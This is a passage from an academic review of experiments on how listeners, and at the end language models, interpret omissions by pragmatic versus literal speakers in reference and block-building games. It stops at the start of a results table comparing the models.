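Research on perspective-taking supports conflicting predictions about how people will treat an AI speaker. Suppose two partners face each other across a table and one says, "Give me the book on the right." The listener has to decide whose right the speaker means. A listener who adapts to the speaker uses the speaker's right, while one who expects the speaker to adapt uses their own.

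In their review, Mayn and colleagues cite experiments by Fischer (2007) and by Duran and colleagues (2011) in which people took a machine's point of view more willingly than another person's. Branigan and colleagues (2011) similarly found that people repeated a computer's choice of words more than a human partner's, and an old computer's more than a modern one's. But Carlson and colleagues (2014) found that people expected a robot to adopt their perspective. Loy and Demberg (2023) found that people described locations from their own point of view more often with a computer than with a human, and more with a modern computer than with an old one.

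Loy and Demberg suggest that people used to think of computers as limited and made allowances for them, but now expect a sophisticated machine to do some of the work. In both the 2011 and 2023 experiments, people made more allowances for the older computer, which seemed less capable, than for the modern one. This supports the idea that perceived ability matters. The two experiments differed in how people treated a human partner compared with the computers. That difference might reflect twelve years of progress in computers, but it might also reflect the tasks, since one involved choosing words and the other describing locations.

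On this account, people who think highly of ChatGPT should expect it to tailor its messages to them and so should draw more inferences from what it leaves out, but they drew fewer. Mayn and colleagues point out that everyone at a table can see that there are two points of view, whereas many people playing a reference game never notice the other messages the sender could have chosen. People may also assume that engineers built perspective-taking into a program designed for spatial instructions, but that ChatGPT would have to work out an unfamiliar game on the spot.

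Peña's result suggests that the machine's apparent goal matters as well as its ability. Applying results from basic computers to chatbots is also risky. *A model of rational interlocutors* makes this point about word choice, arguing that how people adapt to a system researchers present as basic doesn't test what they expect of a language model.

### A program that picks true messages at random

When the sender was a child or ChatGPT, participants had to guess how carefully it chose its messages. Mayn and colleagues removed this uncertainty by telling people that the sender was a simple program that picked at random among the true messages. They recruited 94 people and analysed the answers of 79. Participants first practised choosing messages as the program would, with feedback, then divided points among objects as before.

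If all objects are equally likely, the pragmatic answer should still get two thirds of the points, for the reason given in the previous section. Yet in both halves of the experiment, at least 65 percent of each group consistently split the points evenly. Only one of the 79 participants consistently gave the pragmatic answer about two thirds of them in the first half, and five did in the second.

In training between the halves, 38 of the participants had to tick every message the program could have sent for each object before dividing their points. They kept doing this in the second half and got about 95 percent of it right, so they knew that one object had two possible messages and the other only one. They still split their points evenly. The training mainly led people whose answers had been erratic to settle on an even split.

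The main analysis left out four people in the training group who had averaged below 40 points. They moved up to 50, the same mistake the majority made. Including them makes training appear to help, but only because 50 is closer to 67 than their earlier averages were.

A few participants made the opposite mistake and credited the program with intentions. One objected that it wouldn't make sense to send "green" for a green triangle when "triangle" was available. These participants kept assuming the messages were meant to be helpful, even though the researchers had told them they weren't.

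Most people therefore discounted too much. They were right to stop assuming that the sender was helpful, but they also ignored the remaining evidence for the pragmatic answer. With such a program, always picking the pragmatic answer is right about two thirds of the time, while choosing at random between the two matching objects is right half the time, a loss of about one correct answer in every six ambiguous messages. People who split their points 50:50 still trusted the literal content and gave nothing to the object that the message didn't fit, so this isn't spillover. In the building game, discounting this way might not reduce accuracy, since a literal speaker who omits colours at random gives no clue to the missing colour.

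An even split is also hard to interpret. A person may have rejected the inference because of the speaker, or may never have thought of it. Mayn and colleagues think that many of the even splits in the child condition came from people who reasoned less deeply because they expected little from a child. Their evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they had guessed was 59 percent for the child and 41 percent for the adult, but in the second it was 44 and 41 percent. Someone who never draws an inference has nothing to discount, so an experiment on discounting needs to show that the listener's confidence has fallen.

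### Incomplete alerts from an AI assistant

Outside a reference game, a listener often knows something that helps them work out what a speaker left unsaid. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people use such knowledge when an AI assistant leaves out details under time pressure. The 114 participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, for four delivery drones, and had to click on any number that became critical. Each of the 20 scenes lasted about 17 seconds and followed a briefing that covered either most or only a few of the coming problems. Participants received no scores or other feedback.

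A voice assistant helped them. For 56 people, it announced problems in full and in order ("drone 3, battery low") until it ran out of time. For the other 58, a planning program estimated what the user already knew from the briefing and could shorten the alert to "battery low". A full alert took about 2.8 seconds and a shortened one about 1.7, so shortening alerts left more time for other problems.

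People usually worked out what an incomplete alert left out. Their first click after one was correct 92.7 percent of the time, compared with the 29.0 percent they could have achieved from the words alone. By the end of the scene, they had found the right number after 95.3 percent of incomplete alerts and 97.9 percent of full ones. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to click after the end of an incomplete alert, but because the alert was shorter, they clicked about half a second sooner after its start. Some of this success came from checking the screen, but memory also helped, since people were more likely to click first on a number they had expected to become critical, even after allowing for the value it showed.

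Participants didn't seem to take the omissions as a sign of incompetence. Das and colleagues found no reliable difference in how competent or trustworthy people thought the two assistants were. People rated the assistant with the shortened alerts as helpful in 92.9 percent of scenes, against 83.8 percent for the other. They also caught more problems with it, 85.8 percent against 78.5 percent, and nearly all of the advantage came in scenes with little briefing. These results don't show that omitting details helped, because the alerts also covered different problems and came at different times. Ratings of competence depended more on people's general attitudes, and those who already thought that AI tools communicate well rated their assistant higher.

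This looks very different from the ChatGPT experiment, and Das and colleagues suggest that the way they presented the task may partly explain why. They told participants that the assistant was there to help, and that "Mission Control" had given them and the assistant the same briefing. That fits Peña's finding about shared goals. But no group heard the same alerts without this story, or from a supposed human, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the story mattered.

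Another, simpler reason the results differ is that the briefing gives people knowledge they can use to fill in the message. Suppose it leaves someone 85 percent sure that, if any battery fails, it will be drone 3's. From "battery low," they learn only that the problem is a battery, so they are 85 percent sure it is drone 3's. The literal listener in the previous section's model would reach the same answer without any belief about how the assistant chooses its words. Participants in the ChatGPT game had no such knowledge, so their only reason to prefer one matching object was the belief that a helpful sender would have used different words for the other. People can therefore use what they know to complete an AI's message while doubting that the AI chose its words with them in mind.

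The planning program behind the alerts also had an accurate record of what each briefing contained. An assistant in ordinary use would have to guess what its user had noticed and remembered, and when it guessed wrong, it would leave out details that the user couldn't supply. Das and colleagues did not test how people respond to such omissions.

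## How people adjust to a speaker in a reference game

Once a partner has sent a few messages, a listener can judge the partner by those messages rather than by what children or chatbots are generally like. Psychologists studied this kind of learning with ordinary phrases before they studied it in a reference game. Much of that earlier work concerns a single inference from adjectives like "tall" and "big".

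### Speakers who misuse size words

Suppose a tall cup, a short cup, a tall pitcher and an eraser are on a table, and someone says, "Pick up the tall cup." Until the listener hears "cup", "tall" could refer to either the tall cup or the pitcher. But the tall cup is more likely, because the speaker needs an adjective to distinguish it from the short one and could have called the only pitcher "the pitcher". Eye tracking shows that listeners use this clue within a fraction of a second, looking at the tall cup sooner when the short cup is also there.

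*The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences* (Grodner and Sedivy, 2011) tested whether this inference depends on the speaker. Fifteen of the 31 participants heard an ordinary speaker. The researchers told the other sixteen that the speaker had an "impairment that caused language and social problems". This speaker also added modifiers to 197 of the 234 descriptions that were clear without them, called five objects by the wrong name, and gave a nonexistent location three times.

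The short cup made no difference to people who heard this speaker. They no longer assumed that "tall" was meant to distinguish one cup from another. But they looked towards the two tall objects about as quickly as the other group did, so they still took "tall" to mean tall. They discounted only the implied contrast, even though this speaker sometimes got explicit statements wrong.

The groups were small, however, and the difference between the two speakers for size words was reliable across participants but not across the ten phrases. The experiment also can't show whether people responded to the speaker's usage or to the description of the impairment. *Information Integration in Modulation of Pragmatic Inferences During Online Language Comprehension* (Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt, 2019) reports that Grodner and Sedivy found no effect when they left out the description.

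Ryskin and colleagues then tested the effect of the speaker's usage alone with more people. In two experiments with 108 students, 12 training trials with needless or occasionally wrong size words had no effect on how the students interpreted the same speaker afterwards. The students may not have noticed anything odd, since people who rated how natural the instructions sounded gave needless size words 4.83 out of 5 and necessary ones 4.88.

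In the next experiment, 93 percent of the unreliable speaker's utterances either contained an unnecessary adjective or gave too little detail to identify the object. This weakened the inference by about three quarters but did not remove it. In the final experiment, which included a description of the speaker's impairment, the estimated inference fell to about zero. But when Ryskin and colleagues compared the last two experiments directly, they found no reliable difference in how much the unreliable speaker had reduced the inference.

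People learned much faster in a similar experiment, reported in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability* (Gardner, Dix and colleagues, 2021). The 24 students were not told that the speaker had an impairment, yet they showed no sign of the inference from the first test item onwards. By the researchers' count, they had heard only nine or ten needless adjectives by then. The speaker's faults were also more frequent, occurring in two thirds of the instructions in the main task, compared with about a third in the first experiments by Ryskin and colleagues. With only 24 people, though, it is hard to tell a small remaining inference from none. Gardner and colleagues suggest that people may look for a reason for odd usage and, when they find it in the speaker, change their expectations at once rather than gradually adjust to how often it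 occurs.

### Saying too little and saying too much

Most of these faults were unnecessary words, but the partner in the building game leaves out necessary ones. People seem to draw conclusions about a speaker more readily from omissions than from extra words. In *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences based on Under- and Over-Informative Prenominal Adjective* (Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus, 2016), 32 people heard instructions from two speakers about pictures that included, for example, a big cake and a small one. One speaker said "Click on the big cake" and the other said only "Click on the cake". Participants received no feedback, but they could see that the second instruction fitted both cakes.

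Participants then read new instructions and guessed which speaker had given each one. They attributed 83 percent of the instructions containing "big" or "small" to the speaker who had used these words. They also attributed to that speaker about the same percentage of instructions containing adjectives that neither speaker had used, such as "wide".

Participants might only have learned that one speaker used shorter phrases. To check, the researchers tested another group with instructions like "Click on the green car" for a picture with two green cars, where the adjective doesn't show which car is meant. Participants attributed 68 percent of these to the speaker who had never used an adjective. When the researchers asked a further group to pay attention to clarity, this rose to 88 percent. Participants had learned that this speaker doesn't give listeners the information they need, and expected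 this to be true even when the speaker used adjectives.

Participants drew no such conclusion about a speaker whose adjectives were unnecessary. This held even when the researchers cut the recordings short, so that the extra words got in the way, and showed participants after each trial which object the speaker had meant. Pogue and colleagues explain that people often say more than they need to, so unnecessary words reveal little about a particular speaker. These experiments measured what people expected a speaker to say, which may differ from how they would interpret that speaker's next message.

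Listeners also learn how a particular speaker uses intonation. In *Listeners' adaptation to unreliable intonation is speaker-sensitive*, Roettger and Rimland (2020) tracked people's mouse movements as they followed recorded instructions. When one of two speakers used unconventional intonation, people initially stopped relying on intonation from either. They limited their doubts to the unconventional speaker only after more evidence. Schuster and Degen's *I know what you're probably going to say* found that listeners also adapt to how a speaker uses the uncertainty words "might" and "probably".

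### Two speakers in the reference game

In the reference-game experiment that Mayn reports, participants received no description of the speakers and could learn about them only from the results of their own choices. The analysis includes 97 of the 101 British participants and excludes the four who got fewer than 80 percent of the unambiguous messages right with at least one speaker.

Everyone played with two simulated speakers, one after the other, and the order varied between participants. Each speaker sent 24 ambiguous messages and 8 unambiguous ones as controls. The ambiguous messages worked like "triangle" in the earlier example, where the red triangle is the pragmatic choice. The pragmatic speaker always meant the pragmatic choice, while the literal speaker meant the other matching object in 8 of its 24 ambiguous messages.

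For each message, participants chose an object, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and then learned which object the speaker had meant. The list of available messages changed every time. Mayn hoped the changes would draw attention to what else the speaker could have said, which many people had overlooked in the experiments without feedback.

People almost never doubted the literal content of the ambiguous message, choosing an object that didn't fit it only 10 times out of 4,656. They mostly made the pragmatic choice with both speakers, but increasingly with low confidence when the speaker was literal.

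Mayn combined choice and confidence into a single score with eight steps, from full confidence in the other matching object (lowest) to full confidence in the pragmatic choice (highest). Mayn then used a regression to estimate how the score depended on the speaker and on time, measured in quarters of each speaker's turn. The coefficients are in units of an underlying scale that the regression divides into the eight steps, not in steps of the score.

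The coefficient for speaker type was 0.74 (95 percent credible interval 0.56 to 0.92). The regression codes the pragmatic speaker as +1 and the literal speaker as −1, so the average gap between them was twice that, or 1.48. The gap grew as people gained experience, from about 0.8 in the first quarter to 2.2 in the last. The coefficient for the interaction between speaker and time was 0.24 (0.15 to 0.32).

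Most of this growth came from rising confidence in the pragmatic speaker. Scores generally rose by 0.15 per quarter. Adding the interaction to this trend gives a rise of 0.39 per quarter for the pragmatic speaker, and subtracting it gives a fall of only 0.09 for the literal one. That small fall combines two opposite changes. Some people who had been choosing the other matching object switched to the pragmatic choice, which raised their scores, while others kept making the pragmatic choice but became less sure of it.

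The pragmatic choice was still more likely to be right with the literal speaker, but Mayn doubts that people noticed how often it was right. They may instead have worked out that one answer resolved the ambiguity and treated it as correct, while doubting that the speaker had thought the message through.

This differs from the earlier experiment, in which a program picked true messages at random and most people split their points evenly. Those participants received no feedback while dividing their points, so many may not have discovered the pragmatic choice. They could also express complete uncertainty by giving each object 50 points, whereas here people had to pick one object and could express doubt only through the confidence rating.

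In an earlier analysis of 96 participants, Naszádi and colleagues found that answers to the unambiguous messages showed none of these changes. This fits their prediction that people would doubt only the ambiguous messages. However, this was a fairly easy test of the prediction, because only one object matched each unambiguous message and the speaker never said anything false.

### Learning from one's own guesses

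In the probability model, listeners can learn either from the speaker's choice of message or from whether their own guess was right. When "triangle" turns out to mean the red triangle, listeners who learn from their guesses should become more confident, while those who learn from the choice of message should not. The model predicts the reverse when the speaker sends "blue" for the blue triangle.

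To compare the rules, Mayn looked at pairs of successive ambiguous messages where the earlier one had meant the pragmatic choice. Confidence rose by an estimated 0.16 points from the first message to the second. An intervening message of the "blue" kind did not add to the rise (estimate −0.15, standard error 0.13). The rise came from the literal speaker's messages. It was close to zero with the pragmatic speaker, because many people were already fully confident at the start.

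Mayn concludes that people learned from their own interpretations. Checking whether a guess was right is easier than working out what a speaker could have said, especially in an unfamiliar game. In Schuster and Degen's model, listeners instead learn from the speaker's choices. Both accounts could be right in different settings, since people use "might" and "probably" every day and may find it easier to imagine choosing between them.

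The evidence for this conclusion is limited. With only three "blue" messages per speaker, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The rise after correct guesses could also have other explanations. People may have become more confident as they got used to the game. Or they may have reacted strongly to each misleading message and then gradually recovered, which would produce the same rises between errors even if people learned nothing from the correct guesses.

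If Mayn is right, people give credit to the wrong partner. A partner who avoids an ambiguous message gets no credit for it, because the listener never sees the ambiguity, while a careless partner gains a little trust every time an omission happens to cause no harm.

### Who adapted and who did not

Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. Mayn set aside 25 of the 97 participants as not having adapted, and these 25 fall into two groups with very different problems.

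Some participants switched between the two matching objects with both speakers and scored low throughout. They probably never worked out the pragmatic choice, so they had no inference to lose confidence in. In another experiment in the thesis, people who did worse on tests of logical reasoning and understanding other people's mental states were more likely to answer this way. Mayn suspects the same causes here but did not measure them.

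Other participants gave the same answer almost every time, with at most three exceptions across both speakers. Those who always made the pragmatic choice had clearly found a good strategy, but the literal speaker's eight errors barely affected their confidence. Mayn suggests that they may pay less attention to differences between speakers, and cites studies in which people who were better at updating their working memory adapted more to individual speakers. They may also have been so sure the pragmatic choice was correct that they blamed the speaker for the errors and saw no reason to lower their confidence ratings.

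Mayn calls the remaining 72 people adapters because they fit neither of the other descriptions. Mayn did not test each of them individually for a change in the expected direction, so fewer than 72 may have learned to tell the speakers apart.

Mayn then fitted the probability model to each adapter, using the version in which listeners learn from their own guesses. For each person, Mayn chose the one of 126 settings that best predicted their answers. Each setting combined a starting belief about λ (how pragmatic the speaker is) with a value of β (how much of the belief about the first speaker carries over to the second).

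| Starting belief (mean of λ) | Carry-over (β) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately in favour of a pragmatic speaker (0.86) | 0 | 37 |
| No preference (0.50) | 0 | 6 |
| Moderately in favour of a pragmatic speaker (0.86) | 0.8 | 5 |
| No preference (0.50) | 0.6 | 5 |
| Strongly in favour of a pragmatic speaker (0.94) | 0 | 4 |
| Eleven other combinations | Various | 15 |

Only two of the 72 participants seemed to start out expecting a literal speaker. About half moderately expected a pragmatic speaker and treated the second speaker as a stranger. This agrees with older research on pairs of people who develop shorthand descriptions for things. When they change partners, they usually go back to longer descriptions because they don't expect the new partner to know the shorthand.

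Another ten people in the table showed no carry-over, so at most 25 of the 72 could have shown it. One participant who clearly did met the literal speaker first. Their score dropped from 8 to 7 and stayed there for most of the pragmatic speaker's turn, even though that speaker never misled them. The model predicted 87.5 percent of this person's answers with complete carry-over, compared with 58.3 percent using the most common setting. Mayn explains that people have separate expectations for a particular speaker and for speakers in general, and that some people revise the general ones much more readily after meeting a single speaker.

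### How well the model fits

The model predicted the exact step on the eight-step score 76.0 percent of the time with individual settings, and 71.8 percent of the time with the most common setting used for everyone. The difference is about two of the 48 ambiguous messages each person received.

Mayn reports that this improvement is statistically significant and takes it as evidence that people differ in their starting beliefs and carry-over. But the test is biased towards that conclusion, because Mayn chose each person's setting for its accuracy on the same answers it then had to predict. The most common setting was one of the 126 options, so the best individual setting could never do worse than it and would often do slightly better by chance. A fairer test would choose each person's setting using some of their answers and then predict the rest.

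The number of people assigned to each setting is also uncertain, because several settings sometimes predicted a person's answers equally well. Mayn broke these ties in the way that used the fewest settings, which may have added people to the largest group.

Another weakness is how the model's probabilities are converted into answers. The model gives the pragmatic choice a probability of at least two thirds, so it can't explain why some people chose the other matching object. To accommodate them, Mayn estimated separately for each person which probabilities corresponded to which of the eight steps on the rating scale. This allows for differences in how people use rating scales, but it also means that a probability of, say, 70 percent for the red triangle can count as a prediction that the person will choose the blue one.

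The model also assumes that everyone understands the game from the start. For people who met the pragmatic speaker first, it predicted almost only the two highest steps, but real participants took some time to work out what to do. It also cannot describe people who guessed in response to the literal speaker, such as one participant who kept switching between the two matching objects.

The estimates of carry-over are also limited because each person changed speakers only once. Someone whose confidence stays low after the change may have become wary of speakers in general, or may just have got used to clicking the same rating. Across the group, people's average confidence in a speaker did not clearly depend on whether they met that speaker first or second, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. If people switched between several speakers, researchers could see whether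 their doubts returned with the literal speaker or persisted from one speaker to the next.

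## Whether people's doubts spread beyond the missing information

In the reference game, an unambiguous message is a single symbol for a colour or shape that fits only one object, so there is little in it to doubt. A building instruction contains several numbers, colours and positions, and a builder who has stopped trusting a partner could doubt any of them. Mayn therefore repeated the comparison between a pragmatic and a literal speaker in the block-building game.

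### Building from two partners' instructions

The 80 participants were native English speakers in the UK. Mayn told them that two people in an earlier study had looked at pictures of block structures and written instructions for building them. Participants also wrote instructions for one structure, so they knew what the partners' job involved. The two partners were simulated, but no participant's answers to the final questionnaire suggested that they had realized this. One partner wrote numbers as digits and the other wrote them as words.

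Each partner gave 20 instructions. Eight were fully specified, six left out a colour and six left out the height of a stack. The details the pragmatic speaker left out always matched the ones just mentioned. The literal speaker's missing details matched in only four of twelve cases. In the other eight, the stack was one block taller or shorter than the previous one, or its colour was one of the other four.

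One instruction that Bila and colleagues reproduce calls for three green blocks behind an existing green block and then "a yellow stack to the right of the green one", without giving the yellow stack's height. A typical builder places the green blocks and makes the yellow stack three blocks high as well. The builder can type a question into a text box but knows that nobody will reply, because the partner supposedly wrote the instructions long ago. The builder submits the structure, rates their confidence in it from 1 to 4, and then learns whether it was right and sees the intended structure. With the literal speaker, the yellow stack might turn out to be four blocks high.

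Participants built something other than the expected structure for only 264 of the 1,920 underspecified instructions. Of these, 151 were building errors, such as leaving a gap, which Mayn excluded from the later analyses. The other 113 were guesses at a different colour or height. Most participants (57 of 80) guessed at least once, and they did so more often with the literal speaker.

They also guessed heights more often than colours, which was sensible. When the literal speaker left out a height, the expected height was right a third of the time. If taller and shorter stacks were equally common, guessing either one was just as likely to be right. When the speaker left out a colour, the expected colour was still the best single guess.

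### Confidence in each partner's omissions

Since people rarely guessed, most of what they learned showed in their confidence. Mayn again combined the choice and the confidence rating into an eight-step score and estimated the speaker's effect with a regression, which gave a coefficient of 0.39 (95 percent credible interval 0.27 to 0.50). As before, the average gap between the speakers is twice the coefficient, or 0.78 on the regression's underlying scale.

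The gap grew as the game went on. The coefficient for the interaction between speaker and trial number was 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07). Combined with a slight general upward trend, this means scores rose by about 0.07 per trial with the pragmatic speaker and fell by about 0.05 with the literal one. In the reference game, most of the change came from growing confidence in the pragmatic speaker, partly because many people needed time to discover the inference. Mayn thinks builders make the inference almost automatically, so they started with some confidence that they could lose.

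The order of the partners also mattered, unlike in the reference game. The regression implies a gap between the pragmatic and the literal speaker of about 1.46 among people's first partners, but only about 0.10 among their second. People had less confidence in the pragmatic speaker's omissions if they had worked with the literal speaker first, and more confidence in the literal speaker's omissions if they had worked with the pragmatic speaker first. Mayn suggests that people may not consider another colour until a partner's omission misleads them, and that they then look at the next partner's omissions differently.

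Put another way, people who started with the literal speaker were less confident about both partners' omissions, by about 0.7 on average, but they distinguished between the partners as well as the other group did. If an early run of failures had simply got them used to giving low ratings, their ratings of fully specified instructions should have been lower too.

### Confidence in complete instructions

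After repeatedly seeing the literal speaker's omissions go wrong, builders were still about as confident in that partner's fully specified instructions as in the pragmatic speaker's. Mayn ran the same analysis on these instructions and found no effect of the speaker, the order of the speakers or the trial number. Mayn concludes that builders doubted how this partner left things out, but not the partner's general trustworthiness.

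Together with the effect of order, this suggests that doubt spread more easily between people than between kinds of message. Builders carried their doubts about one partner's omissions over to the next partner's, but apparently not to the first partner's complete instructions. They seem to have learned both that omissions are risky and that one particular person is careless.

### Questions that nobody would answer

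Half of the participants (40 people) typed at least one question. Bila and colleagues counted 297 questions to the literal speaker and 220 to the pragmatic speaker. Each speaker gave the whole group 960 underspecified instructions, so participants questioned 30.9 percent of the literal speaker's and 22.9 percent of the pragmatic speaker's. Among the 40 people who asked anything, the rates were about 62 and 46 percent. Bila and colleagues print 37.1 and 27.5 percent, apparently because they divided by all 20 instructions for each of those 40 people, not only the underspecified ones.

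The questions were about the missing colour or height, as selective discounting would predict. But Mayn's analysis of the questions covers only the underspecified instructions, so it can't show whether anyone also questioned a detail the partner had stated.

Asking questions had no practical benefit, and Mayn thinks participants typed them because low confidence was enough to make it seem worthwhile. Participants may also have wanted to be helpful, since Mayn had told them that their questions would show how people understand written instructions. That could explain why they asked so many questions, but not why they asked the literal speaker more. They still asked the pragmatic speaker almost three quarters as many questions as the literal one, although they could always safely fill in what the pragmatic speaker left out.

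### When a regular mistake stops looking innocent

In an earlier pilot, all of the literal speaker's omissions were misleading. Some participants wrote afterwards that the speaker seemed uncooperative, not just inattentive. Such comments were rare in a second pilot, where a third of the omissions were harmless, so Mayn used that proportion in the main experiment.

The participants who became suspicious had reason to be. If a careless partner's omissions are harmless a third of the time, the probability that twelve in a row will all mislead is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 percent. A partner who misleads on purpose could do so every time. Twelve misleading omissions therefore multiply the odds of bad intent by about 130, and a builder who initially put the chance of it at 1 percent should now put it at about 57 percent. One harmless omission would rule out a partner who always misleads, but not one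 who occasionally leaves out something harmless to avoid suspicion.

More charitably, a partner whose unstated colour is never the last one mentioned may be following a private rule, such as "if I don't name the colour, change it". Either way, perfect regularity makes the error easy for a listener to locate, but it also suggests that the partner is choosing the pattern rather than being careless. A listener who decides that the partner is hostile then has reason to doubt the partner's explicit statements too.

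Mayn designed the partner in the main experiment to seem inattentive, so the results show how people treat that kind of partner. The evidence about partners who seem to mislead on purpose comes only from comments in a pilot. A direct test would vary how often omissions mislead and check whether people become less confident in complete instructions once they suspect bad intent.

### How strong the evidence for selective discounting is

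The clearest weakness is the confidence scale, which has only four steps. A fully specified instruction leaves little to be unsure about, and someone who gives a 4 whenever they are at least 90 percent sure could go from 99 to 92 percent sure without changing their rating. Language models doing the same task gave these instructions average ratings above 3.85, which left almost no room for a difference between speakers. If people's ratings were similarly high, the experiment could have detected a large loss of confidence but would probably have missed a small one.

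Mayn also replaced twelve people who built fewer than 75 percent of the fully specified structures correctly. Most had probably misread instructions or built carelessly. But someone who distrusted the literal speaker enough to change the stated numbers would also have failed this check and been excluded from the analysis.

Another problem is that the fully specified instructions were never wrong, and the feedback kept confirming this. The imaginary listener from the probability model starts out 90 percent sure that the partner is ordinary. Halfway through the literal speaker's turn, this listener might have seen four fully specified instructions, all correct, and six underspecified ones, four of them misleading. The listener would then be about 97 percent sure that the next fully specified instruction would be right. So even someone who used all the evidence perfectly would show almost no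 spillover by that point, and a four-point scale would be too coarse to show what remained.

So the builders' steady confidence shows that they didn't ignore a good record, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a partner who rarely gives complete instructions or whose work they can't check. Researchers could learn more by having each partner state one number incorrectly. If people lost more confidence in the literal speaker than in the pragmatic one after the same mistake, that would reveal a doubt that the earlier ratings did not show.

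There are good replies to these objections, at least for strong spillover. A builder who thought the literal speaker was generally incompetent, and right only about 60 percent of the time, would be unlikely to keep giving complete instructions the top rating, so spillover that large should have been visible. Grodner and Sedivy's small eye-tracking experiment is also evidence against strong spillover. It had neither a rating scale nor a speaker with a perfect record, and listeners still took "tall" to mean tall.

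Neither experiment asked people to trust the speaker with a different job. A builder might accept the literal speaker's numbers but still not want that speaker to check a finished structure or teach a beginner. In the experiments by Pogue and colleagues, people who had heard a speaker leave out necessary adjectives also expected that speaker to use adjectives unhelpfully, so people probably generalise somewhat within the same job. Studies that ask for an overall judgement of a person can help show whether omissions damage that person's overall standing.

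### Teachers who leave things out

Developmental psychologists have asked children to judge teachers who tell the truth but not all of it. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teacher show another puppet one function of a toy. Some of the children already knew that the toy had only that function, while others knew that it had three more. The second group rated the teacher lower, although the demonstration was the same.

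In a second experiment, a teacher showed six-year-olds one function of a new toy. Children explored the toy more widely if this teacher had left something out before. They no longer inferred that a toy does only what the teacher shows, so they checked the rest of the toy themselves. This is close to selective discounting, although the experiment didn't test whether the children also doubted the function the teacher showed.

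Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, asked 28 children of the same ages to rate both kinds of teacher on a scale from 0 to 20. The complete teacher averaged 15.3 and the incomplete one 8.3. When asked why, 17 of the 22 children who gave an explanation mentioned how many functions the teacher had shown or whether the teaching was complete.

Younger children judged the incomplete teacher to be worse only after seeing the complete one. Five-year-olds who saw the complete teacher first gave the two teachers 16.3 and 10.3. Those who saw the incomplete teacher first gave them 15.0 and 15.9, which was not a reliable difference. Four-year-olds showed the same pattern. When another group of four-year-olds saw both teachers before answering, 23 of 32 chose the complete one as better. Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children have trouble imagining what else the teacher could have shown until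 they see an example.

Meeting a good partner first had the opposite effect on the adult builders, making them more lenient towards the careless one. The complete teacher had shown children what a full demonstration looks like, whereas the pragmatic speaker had left out as many details as the literal one and had taught builders that such gaps are usually safe.

These ratings show that omissions lower people's opinion of a teacher, but this isn't necessarily spillover. The experimenter asked how helpful the teacher was and how good a job he did of teaching, and a teacher who leaves out three of four functions has taught badly. Similarly, a builder could call the literal speaker a poor instructor and still trust every number the speaker writes. Even young children seem to distinguish an omission from a falsehood. Twelve four- and five-year-olds rated a teacher who called a ball a "cup" first,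 and gave her 9.6 on average. Children of the same ages who rated the incomplete teacher first gave him 15.4.

Adults also consider why the teacher left something out. In *The effects of information utility and teachers' knowledge*, Bass, Bonawitz and colleagues (2022) asked 1,168 adults to judge teachers who had shown all or only some of a device's functions. Their ratings depended on how many functions the teacher had shown, how valuable these were and how much the teacher knew. This fits the model that Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues propose in *Not by number alone*, in which people judge how carefully teachers selected from what they knew. A teacher who knows little can therefore leave out a great deal and still have chosen carefully.

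The evidence that children make this allowance is less consistent. In the 2022 paper, preschoolers' judgements matched the model at first, but a replication with 24 more preschoolers failed. Seven- and eight-year-olds did consider how much a teacher had shown and how valuable it was. Those who also allowed for the teacher's knowledge tended to mention it without prompting.

There is better evidence that leaving information out can also make people doubt how much a speaker knows. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026), 225 children aged 4 to 11 chose between two speakers. One made empty statements that had to be true, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", and the other said something like "a dibleur is a bird", which the children couldn't check. Children preferred to learn from the second speaker, unless that speaker's claims were obviously false. In another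 experiment, 159 children judged that speakers who said more also knew more.

If saying little makes a speaker seem ignorant, a listener has some reason to doubt what the speaker says next. Participants in the building game had little such reason, because they believed that both instructors had seen the finished structure. The same omissions could reduce trust more when the listener doesn't know what the partner has seen. But the empty statements in Bernard and colleagues' study are a much more extreme case than a missing colour, and the children had little else to judge the speakers by, while the builders had eight complete and correct instructions from each partner.

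## How language models treat a reliable and an unreliable instructor

In the building game, people came to doubt one partner's omissions while still trusting that partner's complete instructions. Bila and colleagues gave the same instructions to language models. They also created a second version of the game, Build What I Mean, in which the builder can spend points to have a question answered. In most earlier tests of how well language models grasp implied meaning, the models had to choose or explain the right interpretation of a sentence. In Build What I Mean, a model has to act on its interpretation, and the feedback shows whether that was wise.

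The training data of language models probably contains many examples of people assuming that an unnamed colour is the same as the last one used. In one collection of dialogues from the video game Minecraft, for example, an architect tells a builder to add another block to a row without naming a colour. The builder matches the last colour used, and the architect has to correct the colour. Programs trained on such dialogues made the same assumption.

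### Turning the building game into text

Human builders placed blocks on an on-screen grid and then saw a picture of the intended structure. The models received everything as text. A prompt described a nine-by-nine grid and set the answer format, in which "Purple,100,50,0" means a purple block on the ground, one square to the right of the centre. The model listed every block in this format and rated its confidence from 1 to 4. The feedback stated whether the structure was right and showed the model's list next to the correct one. If the model had used two purple blocks instead of two green ones, comparing the lists would show that only the colour was wrong.

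Each session was a single conversation with 20 instructions from each speaker, and the order of the speakers varied. The conversation included all of the model's earlier answers and the feedback on them. The model could learn only from this record, because its weights did not change and each session started from scratch. The prompt said that participants in an earlier study had written the instructions, so the results show how models treat a partner they have been led to think is human.

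Bila and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after a pilot. They excluded DeepSeek-R1 because it got too many fully specified instructions wrong and didn't keep to the answer format. They also excluded Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Grok-4.1, which built about as accurately as the chosen models, because their confidence ratings were always close to the maximum. The chosen models may therefore be more sensitive to missing information than language models in general. To be included, a model had to give lower confidence ratings for underspecified instructions, but it didn't have to respond differently to the speakers.

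### Confidence in the two instructors

Over 30 sessions of the version with confidence ratings, each model received 360 underspecified instructions from each speaker. The averages below come from regressions that Bila and colleagues fitted to the ratings.

| Model | Underspecified, pragmatic speaker | Underspecified, literal speaker | Difference | Fully specified, pragmatic speaker | Fully specified, literal speaker |
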